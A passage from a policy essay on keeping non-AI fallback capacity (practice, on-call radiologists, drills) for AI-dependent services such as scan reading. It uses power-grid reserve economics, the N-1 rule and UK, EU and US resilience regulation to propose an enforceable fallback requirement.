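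Simulators can provide that feedback without delaying anyone's care. A cockpit simulator that trains fast reactions is expensive, but Bainbridge noted that simple pictures are enough for learning to spot some kinds of fault. Radiology suits this kind of practice because an old scan looks the same to the reader as a new one. The department could assemble practice sets from scans with known diagnoses, most of them normal, as in real work. The sets should include rare and misleading cases and change often, since the airline pilots seem to have gained little from rehearsing a few familiar faults.

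Casner and colleagues also considered asking pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubted that people can do this for long with a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge doubted that making operators keep a log would help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Telling radiologists to stay alert while they check the AI's drafts would probably achieve little.

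The AI could instead hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a finding. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues think they might help, but whether they preserve professional skill over years is unknown. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with 968 people, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The participants practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. A radiologist who records a finding first also practises the skill, and then gets immediate feedback from the AI's marks.

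If radiologists did this for every scan, they would work at their unaided speed and the AI would save no time. Doing it for 5 scans in every 100 would add about 5% to the working day, or 24 minutes. Those five scans would also serve as a small daily test. If one of them was an old scan with a known diagnosis, the ten radiologists would together produce 400 unaided readings of such scans in eight working weeks. Quarterly drills would take two and a half years to produce as many.

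## What redundancy costs and when it is worth paying for

Practising without AI takes up radiologists' working time, and keeping more radiologists on call costs money even in a year when the AI never fails. Grid operators have bought standby capacity for decades, and a hospital can compare its own costs with those in their accounts.

### What grids pay

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 American states. Wholesale power there cost a total of $67.0 billion in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor.

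| What PJM's customers paid for | 2025 cost | Per megawatt-hour (MWh) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning reserve | $151 million | $0.19 | 0.2% |
| Slower reserves | $24 million | $0.03 | Under 0.1% |
| Black start | $51 million | $0.06 | 0.1% |
| Generating capacity | $10.6 billion | $13.09 | 15.8% |

A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $2.80 for all the reserves and the black-start plants together. These prices can change a lot from year to year. Spinning reserve cost twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, while black start cost a third less.

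Reserves are this cheap because the power plants already exist, and the payment only compensates owners for holding back some output for a few hours. Capacity payments, in the last row, reward owners for having plants available when demand peaks, and they nearly quadrupled in a year. At the end of 2025, PJM's plants could produce about 18% more than the year's highest demand. Some of the capacity money therefore pays for spare plants, but much of it pays for plants that PJM needs to meet peak demand. Spare generation probably costs well above 0.3% of the bill and well below 16%. A hospital would find a similar gap between the cost of paying an existing radiologist to be available and the cost of employing another one.

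N-1 also leaves transmission capacity unused, and the amount depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of lines. With four identical lines between two regions, operators must keep a quarter of the capacity free. *Electricity transmission reliability* (Ovaere and Proost, 2016) analyses a model network in which each region also has a line inside it. When one of the four main lines fails in that network, the power no longer divides evenly, and one surviving line carries 37.5% of the total. If each line can carry 1,000 MW, operators can schedule only 2,667 MW of the 4,000 MW capacity between the regions, leaving a third unused.

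The cost of that unused third is hard to measure in a real grid. Britain's grid operator, NESO, spent £3,093 million on balancing supply and demand in the year to March 2026, according to its *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). Congested power lines are the largest part of that cost. When the lines south from Scotland are full, NESO pays Scottish wind farms to produce less and plants elsewhere to produce more. In March 2026, congestion cost £287.5 million. Keeping capacity free on those lines for N-1 adds to the cost, but NESO doesn't report how much, and some lines would be congested even without the rule.

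### What a power cut costs

To decide whether these sums are worth paying, planners need the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity they don't receive. The economics consultancy Brattle surveyed customers in Texas, asking each to consider eight imaginary power cuts. Households chose what they would pay to avoid a cut, and businesses estimated their losses. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) gives these results for a cut without warning on a weekday afternoon, in dollars per MWh and rounded here to the nearest hundred:

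| Length of cut | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 666,900 | 22,700 | 35,700 |
| 8 hours | 1,400 | 195,600 | 6,500 | 10,400 |
| 16 hours | 1,100 | 239,300 | 9,500 | 13,600 |

The figure for small businesses is high because they use little electricity. A shop that loses $2,000 of trade in an hour when it would have used 3 kilowatt-hours has a value of lost load of about $667,000 per MWh. Staff at the Texas regulator wanted to give such businesses less weight and proposed $30,000 per MWh for all customers, Utility Dive reported. Leaving out the large factories connected directly to the transmission grid, which operators seldom cut off in the same way, would raise the one-hour average to $61,394. The regulator adopted Brattle's estimates, according to the firm's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*, but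 a single survey could support a wide range of values.

The latest British estimate of the value of lost load, which is the value customers put on avoiding a power cut, is £23,271 per MWh, almost the same as the 2011 figure after adjusting for inflation. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found that people now put a lower value on avoiding a short power cut, perhaps because more of their devices run on batteries. But they also use less electricity, so the value per MWh has hardly changed. NERA questions whether to keep quoting the figure per MWh. Customers mind a winter cut more than a summer one, yet the winter value per MWh is lower because they use more electricity in winter.

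Long power cuts also cause harm that short ones don't. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts with the value of lost load and adds costs that the usual figure omits.

Even a rough estimate of the value of lost power is enough to justify holding some reserve. At the Texas figure for a one-hour cut, PJM's $175 million of reserves would be worth their cost if they prevented the loss of about 4,900 MWh a year, which PJM's customers use in about three minutes. It is harder to decide how much reserve to hold and against which failures.

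### The case against N-1

Gjerde and Kjølle (2017) point out in *Electricity supply security* that N-1 does not account for how likely an outage is or how large an area would lose power. Operators leave the same spare capacity on a line on a calm day as in a storm, whether its failure would black out a city or a few farms.

Ovaere and Proost propose weighing the cost of interruptions against the benefit of carrying more power. Suppose $n$ identical lines with a total capacity of $K$ carry a scheduled flow of $k$. If $p_i$ is the chance that exactly $i$ lines are working, and $V$ is the value of lost load, the expected cost of load shedding in an hour is

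$$E = V\sum_{i=0}^{n} p_i \max\left(0,\; k-\frac{i}{n}K\right).$$

The term in brackets is the power that the working lines can't carry. Operators should keep raising $k$ until one more megawatt adds as much to this cost as it saves by replacing expensive local generation.

In their illustrative example, each line has a 0.02% chance of being out and lost load is valued at €5,000 per MWh. With four 1,000 MW lines, N-1 allows 3,000 MW. Carrying 3,250 MW would save about €1,800 an hour in cheaper generation, but add about €1,000 an hour in expected load shedding and €300 for the risk that the overload spreads into a blackout. The extra 250 MW would therefore be worth carrying. In a storm that made line failures ten times as likely, the expected cost would rise to about €13,000 an hour, far more than the saving.

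The gain from using a better rule than N-1 may be small. In Ovaere and Proost's main example, the best rule produced 3% more net benefit than N-1. They also cite a study of a small test grid in which the gain was 0.3% in normal weather and 7.1% in bad weather. Their rule is stricter than N-1 when failures are likely enough.

The European Union funded the GARPUR project to develop a rule of this kind for real grids. Planners using its method choose the plan with the lowest combined cost of measures taken and expected interruptions, provided the chance of an unacceptable outcome stays below a fixed limit. They can ignore unlikely failures if the expected cost of doing so is small enough.

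*Results and recommendations towards stakeholders* (Wehenkel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017) reports a saving of about 25%, or €130 million, in one Norwegian case. The grid operator Statnett compared two ways of expanding the network that supplies the Stavanger area. The more secure design would have reduced the expected cost of power cuts, but by much less than it added to construction costs. The 25% is the difference between two designs for one area, so it doesn't show what Europe would save by giving up N-1. The French operator concluded that the new approach would give similar reliability at lower cost, according to CORDIS's *New reliability criteria for power system management*, which gives no figure for the saving.

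### Six rules compared

Heylen, Ovaere and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium simulated N-1 and five alternatives on two small test networks in *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of Reliability Criteria* (2018). They added up the cost of precautions, actions after a failure, and interruptions. The table sets the cost of N-1 at 100 and shows load shedding as the equivalent minutes without power per year.

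| Rule | Cost, 5-node network | Minutes lost | Cost, 24-node network | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | 100 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Prepare for the likeliest failures instead | 87.3 | 0.008 | 93.0 | 0.3 |
| Also weigh probabilities and costs, but plan no load shedding | 34.6 | 0.005 | 88.7 | 0.3 |
| Weigh probabilities and costs, and allow load shedding | 26.6 | 18.9 | 81.4 | 14.1 |
| The same, with a limit on total load shedding | 33.8 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
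| The same, with a limit for each group of customers | 34.5 | 0.2 | 88.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the saving in both networks came from comparing the price of a precaution with the price of acting after a failure, and from no longer preparing for some very unlikely generator failures. Also allowing planned load shedding saved a little more but left customers without power for much longer. In a hospital, the equivalent of the cheaper approach would be to pay radiologists mainly when the hospital calls them in, instead of paying them to sit idle every day.

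The huge saving in the five-node network is a poor guide to real grids, and Heylen and colleagues say that only the general trends should carry over. They simulated 72 representative hours of the year, kept failure rates constant whatever the weather, and used Norwegian figures for the value of lost load. Their simplified model of power flows also left out voltage problems, so it couldn't have reproduced the collapse in Spain and Portugal.

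The cheapest rule can also be unfair, because it first cuts off the customers with the lowest value of lost load. When the five-node network was under stress, this rule concentrated interruptions on a few customers much more than N-1 did, though the 24-node network showed the opposite. If a hospital always postponed the scans whose delay seemed to matter least, it might keep making the same patients wait.

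### Why operators keep N-1

Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2013) acknowledge in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* that engineers had proposed probabilistic rules since the 1970s, but grid operators and regulators had not accepted any of them. They list four obstacles: poor data, heavy computation, the difficulty of dividing costs among regions and customers, and weak methods for showing that society would benefit.

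N-1 avoids most of these problems. Two engineers who check the same model of a grid will get the same answer. The alternative, a probabilistic method, requires failure rates for every component in every kind of weather, plus a value of lost load for each group of customers. Iceland's grid operator tried this method in its control room, and it gave operators useful information. But according to Heylen and colleagues, the operators complained that they couldn't tell why the risk indicator rose.

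Operators also adjust N-1 without calculating probabilities. Parts of the United Kingdom's grid must withstand two simultaneous failures, while some remote parts of Norway's don't have to withstand any. Planners already use probabilities to decide how much generation to build. The Texas Administrative Code allows an average of one shortage in ten years and limits how long and how large shortages may be.

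Poor data are an even stronger reason to use N-1 when the component is an AI system. Utilities have decades of records for transformers, but an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year, and the old model's record is a weak guide to how reliable the new one will be. A manager who wanted to cut the fallback could easily defend a low guess at the chance of a long withdrawal. Under N-1, the manager would have to argue that the AI can't fail at all, which is much harder.

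The main argument against redundancy is its cost. A rule that ignores cost is easier to accept when it is cheap to follow, as it is for a large grid but not for the imaging department.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a reserve costs $P$ a year, prevents $w$ delays on each day of an outage, and each delay costs $c$. If the hospital expects $D$ outage days a year, the reserve is worth holding when

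$$D \times w \times c > P.$$

The prices in this example are invented. During an outage, the hospital's four on-call radiologists each read 50 scans a day, which prevents 200 delays. If each delayed scan costs $50, they save $10,000 a day, so a yearly retainer of $100,000 is worth paying if the hospital expects more than 10 outage days a year. If their unaided speed has fallen to 40 scans a day, they prevent only 160 delays and the threshold rises to 12.5 days. If they still read 50 scans a day but the hospital pays them an extra $20 per scan, it saves only $30 per scan and the threshold rises to almost 17 days.

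Ordinary outages fall far short of justifying the cost of an on-call radiologist. An AI that is available 99.17% of the time, as Anthropic reported for its API in spring 2026, is down for the equivalent of three working days a year. Most of those outages would also end before the radiologist could arrive and read a scan.

Whether the retainer is worth paying for therefore depends almost entirely on how often long withdrawals happen. If each lasts 19 days, the hospital would need to expect one about every two years to justify the retainer. Nobody knows the real rate. If the withdrawal of June 2026 was the only one of its kind in four years of widespread use, that record is statistically compatible with anything from about one in 160 years to 1.4 a year. This corresponds to between 0.1 and 26 expected outage days a year, and the threshold of 10 lies well inside that range.

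The result also depends on how the hospital counts the cost of delay. A flat $50 treats a scan that waits a day like one that waits a month. If the department postpones $p$ scans a day for $T$ days and later clears $s$ extra scans a day, patients wait a total of

$$\frac{1}{2}\,pT^2\left(1+\frac{p}{s}\right)$$

scan-days. Total waiting grows with the square of the length of the outage. After 19 days with overtime and on-call staff, followed by overtime alone until the backlog is gone, the total is 72,200 scan-days. Without the on-call staff, the department would postpone 400 scans a day instead of 200, and the total would be 216,600. If each day of waiting cost $5, the four radiologists would save $722,000 in a single withdrawal, and their retainer would be worth paying even if withdrawals came only once in seven years.

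Public authorities sometimes buy more reserve than a calculation like this supports. Britain's standard for generating capacity allows for an expected three hours of shortage a year. An extra megawatt of capacity running in those hours would prevent 3 MWh of lost load, worth about £70,000 at NERA's value. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which advises the government, notes that ministers and the grid operator have in practice aimed for much more security than the standard. If they paid £70,000 for a megawatt needed for only one hour a year, they would in effect be valuing a lost MWh at £70,000. They may be overpaying because they fear the blame for a blackout, or the usual values for lost load may leave out some of the harm.

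Whatever the estimated odds of losing the AI, the imaging department could apply N-1 to its promise to read the 300 urgent scans on the day they arrive. It could then use the break-even rule to decide how many routine scans to cover. Karangelos and colleagues similarly have grid operators first make extremely severe outcomes very unlikely and then minimise the expected cost of everything else.

### What it costs to keep people ready

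Practicing without AI costs money even if there is never an outage. Suppose each of a department's ten radiologists works without AI one day in 20 and reads 50 scans that day instead of 100. The department loses 2.5% of its reading capacity, or a quarter of one radiologist's work. If a radiologist costs the hospital $400,000 a year (an invented figure), the practice costs $100,000 a year.

The retainer and the practice together cost $200,000. Without AI, the hospital would need ten more radiologists, at a total cost of $4 million a year, so these precautions would use up 5% of the gross saving. Eight on-call radiologists, enough for full N-1 cover with overtime, would raise the share to 7.5%. Finding eight qualified people who are free on a weekday at short notice may be harder than paying for them.

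The invented retainer of $25,000 per person is not far from what some health services pay. Under the national contract in England, senior hospital doctors receive a supplement of 1% to 8% of basic salary for being on call, depending mainly on how often they are on call and how quickly they must respond. At 8%, a doctor on $300,000 would receive $24,000. But many of those doctors are on call at nights and weekends for the hospital that already employs them. Keeping someone free during working hours would probably cost more, because they would have to give up other work.

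Conventional software is much cheaper to keep ready. A bank that runs its old payment-screening rules alongside an AI model pays for some computing and for somebody to keep the rules up to date, but it doesn't need a second set of staff.

Cash is an older system that lets shops keep trading when card networks fail, as long as people carry it and tills can accept it. In 2019 Britain's Access to Cash Review, an independent inquiry, put the cost of the country's cash system at about £5 billion a year. Much of that is fixed, since cash machines, vans and sorting centres cost nearly as much to run when people use them less. If the number of cash payments halves, the cost of each one almost doubles, and banks and shops have more reason to give cash up. Hospitals could give up manual skills for the same reason, since a training programme for reading scans without AI costs about the same whether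 they need the skill every day or twice a year.

### Why one hospital may buy too little

A hospital that pays for a reserve doesn't receive all of the benefit. Suppose that of the $50 cost of a delayed scan, the hospital bears $15 in complaints, rescheduling and lost income. Patients, their employers and neighbouring hospitals bear the other $35. The hospital's own break-even point is then

$$\frac{100{,}000}{200 \times 15} \approx 33 \text{ days},$$

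although for society as a whole it is still 10. If the hospital expects 20 outage days a year, it will save money by going without the reserve, and everyone together will be worse off.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose two companies bid to read the hospital's 365,000 scans a year, and only one keeps four radiologists on call. This reserve raises its costs by $100,000 a year, or 27 cents a scan. The hospital can easily compare the prices but can't easily tell whether the reserve would work, so the company without one may win. The other company then has to drop its reserve or lose the next contract too.

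Long gaps between failures also weaken the incentive to maintain a fallback. If a long withdrawal has a 10% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for four years has about a two-in-three chance of never facing one, while cutting the retainer saves money every year.

Organisations have some reasons to protect themselves. A bank that can't process payments may lose customers for good, and a hospital's doctors care about patients regardless of the finances. Organisations are likely to underspend on fallbacks most where customers can't switch, where most of the harm falls on outsiders, or where managers expect a government rescue because everyone will fail together.

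### Who could pay

Grid operators mostly avoid this problem by charging everybody. PJM's $51 million for black start comes to six cents per MWh across the whole market, so no supplier can undercut the others by refusing to contribute. Services that rely on AI could copy this or pay in other ways:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital must fund its own reserve | Rivals face the same duty | Small hospitals pay more per scan |
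| A charge on every scan funds a common reserve | Nobody gains by opting out | The reserve may be too small if every hospital loses the same AI |
| The government pays | It can cover rare, nationwide failures | Ministers may cut the budget after a few quiet years |
| Hospitals compensate patients for delays | Each hospital can find the cheapest way to avoid them | Money arrives after the harm, and a hospital may not have enough |
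| The AI supplier compensates hospitals | The supplier gains by being more reliable | The bill may exceed what it can pay |

A charge of 27 cents a scan would fund four on-call radiologists for each hospital that contributed. If the hospitals used different AI systems and rarely failed together, they could share fewer radiologists and charge less. Britain and Sweden's approach to cash is closer to the first row, since they require large banks to help keep cash available.

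Compensation from suppliers works badly for the largest failures. If an outage delayed 500 scans a day at each of 1,000 hospitals for 19 days, the supplier would owe $475 million at $50 a scan. Few suppliers would accept that much liability, and those that did would raise their prices. Compensation also wouldn't provide radiologists to read the scans during the outage.

Buyers of fallback capacity should pay for capacity that works. A hospital could pay its on-call radiologists part of their retainer for being available and the rest after a successful drill. If three of the four radiologists came and each read 42 scans instead of 50, the hospital would have received 126 of the 200 readings it was paying for, or 63%.

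## Writing and enforcing a fallback requirement

A hospital can save money by going without a fallback, and competition may push it to do so. Hospitals may therefore need a rule that applies to all of them. Laws in Britain, the European Union and the United States already make some organisations plan for failures, but none of the binding rules below expressly requires a way to work without AI.

### What present rules require

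Besides the laws, two voluntary documents are relevant. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* in December 2025 with partners in five other countries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Fallback | Must it work without AI? | Minimum capacity | Test |
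|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers, payment firms | Yes, in effect | No | Each firm sets its own tolerance | Regular scenario tests |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers to finance | Only for the supplier's own services | No | None for the customer | Yes |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | Yes | No | Enough for the firm's needs | At least yearly |
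| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Makers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Optional | No | None | None for a fallback |
| US hospital rules | Most hospitals | Yes, for emergencies in general | No | None for reading scans | Two exercises a year |
| Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC | Nobody | Yes | Yes | None | No interval |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Yes, for high-risk outside systems | It recommends considering this | None | No interval |

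British financial firms must identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and stay within it during severe but plausible disruption. They have had to meet this standard in full since March 31, 2025. The tolerance must include a length of time, but each firm chooses how long. Shelby notes that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies these rules to AI as it does to any other technology.

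A bank could comply by having a second AI supplier, if that kept the service within its tolerance in every scenario it has to test. But the US government restricted models from two companies in 2026, so a bank would struggle to dismiss an order covering several American suppliers as implausible. Supervisors could ask banks to test for such an order now, without a new law.

Britain's critical third parties regime covers suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The rules date from January 2025 but bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The Treasury first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives July 13, 2026 as the start of oversight.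 The Treasury added five more companies on November 17, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but the regime covers only specific services at each company. Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. Tech Monitor adds that they must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. These requirements should make failures rarer, but they don't give a bank another way to work during one. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

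DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is more specific. Financial firms must keep enough backup computing capacity for their needs, set recovery times for each function, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. They also need a tested plan for leaving any outside supplier whose service supports a critical function. A spare AI model on another company's cloud would count as backup capacity, so a bank can comply without any non-AI fallback. EU regulators also directly oversee 19 technology companies, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

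The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems concern the AI itself. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them safely. Article 15 requires robustness and mentions backup plans as one optional way to achieve it. A hospital could therefore stop a fully compliant system and have too few people to read the scans.

These two articles don't apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes that the EU adopted on July 8, 2026. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Imaging AI would normally fall in the later group, because EU law treats it as a medical device. Even then, a model already on the market can stay there without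 meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly.

American hospitals have stricter duties for electricity than for AI. To treat Medicare patients, they must have an emergency plan and hold two exercises a year. They must also test their emergency generators under load for 30 minutes every month. Separate data-security rules require a plan for protecting patient records while the hospital works in emergency mode. A hospital can limit its exercises to fires and floods and still meet all these duties without finding out how many scans it can read without AI.

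The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It advises operators to ensure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, to set thresholds for switching back, and to plan how to bypass the AI in an emergency. It also recommends contracts that let the operator turn AI features off, which would help only if the equipment still worked without them. The guidance does not specify how much the fallback must deliver, how soon, or for how long, and it describes all these actions as voluntary.

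British authorities have made several statements about AI in 2026, but the FCA has ruled out AI-specific rules, partly because the technology changes within months. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejects a parliamentary committee's view that the Bank of England is taking a "wait and see" approach. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly told firms to strengthen their management of suppliers and their recovery from incidents, among other things, as RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* reports. Shelby points out that the statement introduced no new rules, despite that headline. It mainly concerned attackers who use AI. In October the FCA added examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing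 critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### What makes a grid standard enforceable

NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, names the organisations that must carry out its studies and requires them to record how they divide the work, so an auditor knows whom to ask if a study is missing. British finance similarly makes a named senior manager answerable for each important area. But Shelby observes that the teams who govern AI and the teams who plan for disruption rarely share a register. Both groups may know about an AI system when neither has arranged a fallback for it.

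Grid planners must assess their network every year and vary their assumptions, for example by raising the demand forecast. If a piece of equipment would take a year or more to replace and they might not have a spare, they must also study how the grid would perform without it. A hospital could do the same for staff. Radiologists take much longer than a year to train, so the hospital should know what its fallback could deliver if two of them resigned.

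When a study shows that the grid would break its limits, planners must write a corrective plan and review it every year. They violate the standard if they fail to do the study or write the plan. Finding a weakness is not a violation, so planners have less reason to hide it.

Planners must keep dated evidence for three years, and enforcement staff can check it through audits, spot checks, investigations and complaints. The standard also sets the severity of violations in advance. Skipping the required studies for one of the categories P2 to P7 is a moderate violation, skipping two is high, and skipping three or more, or having no annual assessment, is severe. Planners must send their results to neighbouring planners within 90 days and answer any written comments within another 90, so outsiders with a stake in the grid can challenge the work.

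Most of this evidence consists of studies and documents, which can be in order even when the grid is at risk. Planners had found no breach of N-1 before the blackout in Spain and Portugal. NERC's reserve standard is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an operator must recover within 15 minutes of a large loss of supply. Such losses happen fairly often on a grid, but a hospital might go years without a long AI outage, so a regulator would have to rely on drills for the same kind of evidence.

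### A model requirement

A fallback rule could combine planning with proof of performance:

> The operator of a listed service must deliver at least the minimum volume within the time limit after any listed contingency, and keep delivering it for the required duration. The operator must use people or conventional software that the same contingency would not disable. It must prove this in a drill at every test interval, report the result and correct any shortfall.

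This wording is a proposal, not an existing standard. The imaging department's entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the imaging department |
|---|---|
| Service | Reading 1,000 scans a day, of which 300 are urgent |
| Contingencies | The supplier has an outage or withdraws the model; the AI fails two tests in a row on known cases; an order or a security flaw takes all AI offline. In each case, one radiologist is also absent |
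| Minimum volume | Every urgent scan on the day it arrives, and enough routine scans that none waits more than 14 days |
| Time limit | Two hours for urgent scans, the next morning for routine ones |
| Duration | 19 days |
| Independence | Staff can read and report scans with every connection to the AI supplier blocked. Help from other hospitals counts for at most 150 readings a day |
| Test interval | One drill a quarter, on a day that staff don't know in advance |
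| Reporting | Drill results within 30 days, and every loss of the AI that lasts more than two hours |

The 19 days match the withdrawal of June 2026. One event is a weak basis for a rule, and the choice matters because the duration determines how much capacity the hospital needs. Suppose $a$ routine scans arrive each day and the department reads $r$ of them, oldest first. After an outage of $T$ days, $T(a-r)$ scans are waiting, and a new one will wait $T(a-r)/r$ days if the AI stays out. To keep that wait within $W$ days, the department needs

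$$r \ge \frac{aT}{T+W}.$$

With 700 routine scans a day, a 19-day outage and a 14-day limit, $r$ must be at least 403. Adding the 300 urgent scans gives a minimum of 703 a day. For an outage of 130 days, like the recovery in Ireland, the minimum would be 932, almost the department's normal workload. Because the minimum volume depends on the length of the outage, a regulator can't set the two separately.

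The department's original plan meets the 19-day standard. With one radiologist absent, the other nine and the four on call can read 740 scans a day, including overtime. But the rate in the invented drill was 42 scans a day per person. At that rate, with one regular radiologist absent, the department would need six people on call to reach 703 scans a day. Or it could keep four on call and use practice to bring everyone back to about 48 scans a day. The department would have to choose one of these in its correction plan and set a date.

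The time limit also depends on how fast radiologists read unaided. About 75 urgent scans arrive in two hours. Nine radiologists working at half their unaided pace in the first hour and at full pace in the second can read about 84 scans at the planned speed, but only 71 at the speed in the drill.

The reports could use established engineering measures such as the mean time between failures, which *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) suggests for AI systems. The paper applies its framework to data that includes OpenAI's status records. An AI that fails four times in 2,000 hours of use has a mean time between failures of 500 hours. Hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and should report each model version separately.

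Sharing reports would also produce evidence faster. One hospital needs ten drills to collect 400 unaided readings of scans with known diagnoses, but ten hospitals could collect them in one quarter.

As in NERC's standard, a poor drill result should not be a violation, because hospitals would arrange easy drills to avoid penalties. The regulator should instead penalize hospitals for skipping a drill, hiding a result or leaving a shortfall uncorrected. Suppose a hospital saves $100,000 a year by secretly dropping its on-call staff, and inspectors visit once every five years. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine must exceed $500,000 if inspectors always notice, or $1 million if they notice half the time. Fines that large could hurt the hospital's patients, so a regulator might prefer more frequent visits, published drill results and a named manager who is accountable for the fallback.

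### When waiting may be safer

A fallback rule could harm patients if it made staff work without AI when waiting would be better. In the randomised trials of colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas in more patients when they used AI. If AI helps radiologists to a similar degree and the system will be back in an hour, they have little reason to read a routine scan before then. The model requirement allows them to wait, because its time limit for routine scans is the next morning.

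In a longer outage, radiologists can read scans without the AI and run the AI check once it is back. Suppose they find 92 of every 100 serious conditions with AI and 85 without it (invented figures). If the scans wait 19 days for the AI, doctors learn of all 92 conditions late. If radiologists read the scans right away, doctors learn of 85 promptly, and the later AI check could catch most of the other seven. Radiologists would need to reread only the scans where the AI's result differs from theirs.

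The argument is stronger when an unpractised person could cause an accident by taking over. For example, someone who hasn't run a chemical process by hand for years may do more damage than a controlled stop would. For each contingency, operators should therefore use their drill results to compare three options in advance: working without AI, waiting and stopping. Only work that meets an error limit should count towards the minimum volume, because otherwise a department could pass its drill by reading 703 scans carelessly.

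### Services that people cannot take over

A non-AI fallback can use conventional software as well as people. If a bank screens a million payments a day with AI and one person could check 200 a day, replacing the AI with staff alone would take 5,000 people. If the bank instead applied fixed rules to every payment and held only the riskiest 1% for staff to check, it would need 50. The rules would probably miss some fraud that the AI would have caught, so the bank might also lower the limit on large transfers until the AI was working again.

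Some work would be even harder for people to take over. According to the British authorities' statement in May, the best AI models are already better than skilled human practitioners at cyber work, and they work faster and at larger scale. A company that relies on AI to stop attacks at that speed can't hand the job to its staff. It could instead keep conventional defences running and prepare to disconnect its less important systems.

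A planned shutdown of this kind can be acceptable instead of a fallback. The railway signals near Gothenburg turned red when their two programs gave different results, which stopped the trains safely. But if the signals stayed red for 19 days, passengers would have no trains. An operator should be allowed to rely on a shutdown only while stopping the service does less harm than running it badly, which would almost never be true of an emergency department.

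AI can also create a service that didn't exist before. A rural clinic might use it to screen patients for eye disease because no specialist works nearby. Losing the AI for 19 days would mostly delay routine checks, and the clinic could send eye images from patients with new symptoms to a specialist elsewhere. Requiring the clinic to employ its own specialist could end the service. Five years later, though, patients may rely on the clinic, and the nearest hospital may have closed its own screening programme. The clinic should therefore review its fallback as use of the service grows.

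### Old methods and paper compliance

The model requirement specifies what the service must deliver and which failures it must survive. A hospital could therefore replace its fallback with any conventional method that passed the same drill. A rule that instead required radiologists to keep paper forms and a particular viewing program would preserve both long after better options appeared. The FAA likewise set a standard of coverage for its radio beacons, then closed the ones it no longer needed.

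The requirement excludes AI from the fallback. This exclusion would waste money if independent AI systems became dependable enough to survive the same contingencies. Regulators could review it every three years, using records of shared outages and errors.

Standards also change slowly. NERC's board adopted the fifth version of its planning standard in November 2018, and a slightly corrected text took effect in July 2023. An AI supplier might replace its model many times in that period. Legislators could put the lasting parts of a fallback rule, such as the duty to hold drills, into law and let regulators update the list of contingencies every year.

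Paper compliance, in which a fallback exists only in documents, is probably the hardest problem to solve. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA, shows why firms may be tempted to settle for paperwork. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 81% of firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances, while only 24% say they understand these systems in depth. About 100 firms completed the survey and described their own practices, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

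Drills make it harder to comply only on paper, but managers can rig those too, for example by calling in extra staff. To prevent this, an inspector could choose the day, count the people at work and compare the count with an ordinary week's rota. The inspector, rather than a manager, could also phone the on-call radiologists. These checks cost little, and inspectors can do them without knowing how the AI works.

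### Graded duties and exemptions

Full drills every quarter would be excessive for most uses of AI. A regulator could match the duty to the harm that losing the service would cause:

| Effect of losing the service | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to life within hours | Urgent scans | A non-AI fallback, a minimum volume that the regulator sets, and quarterly drills |
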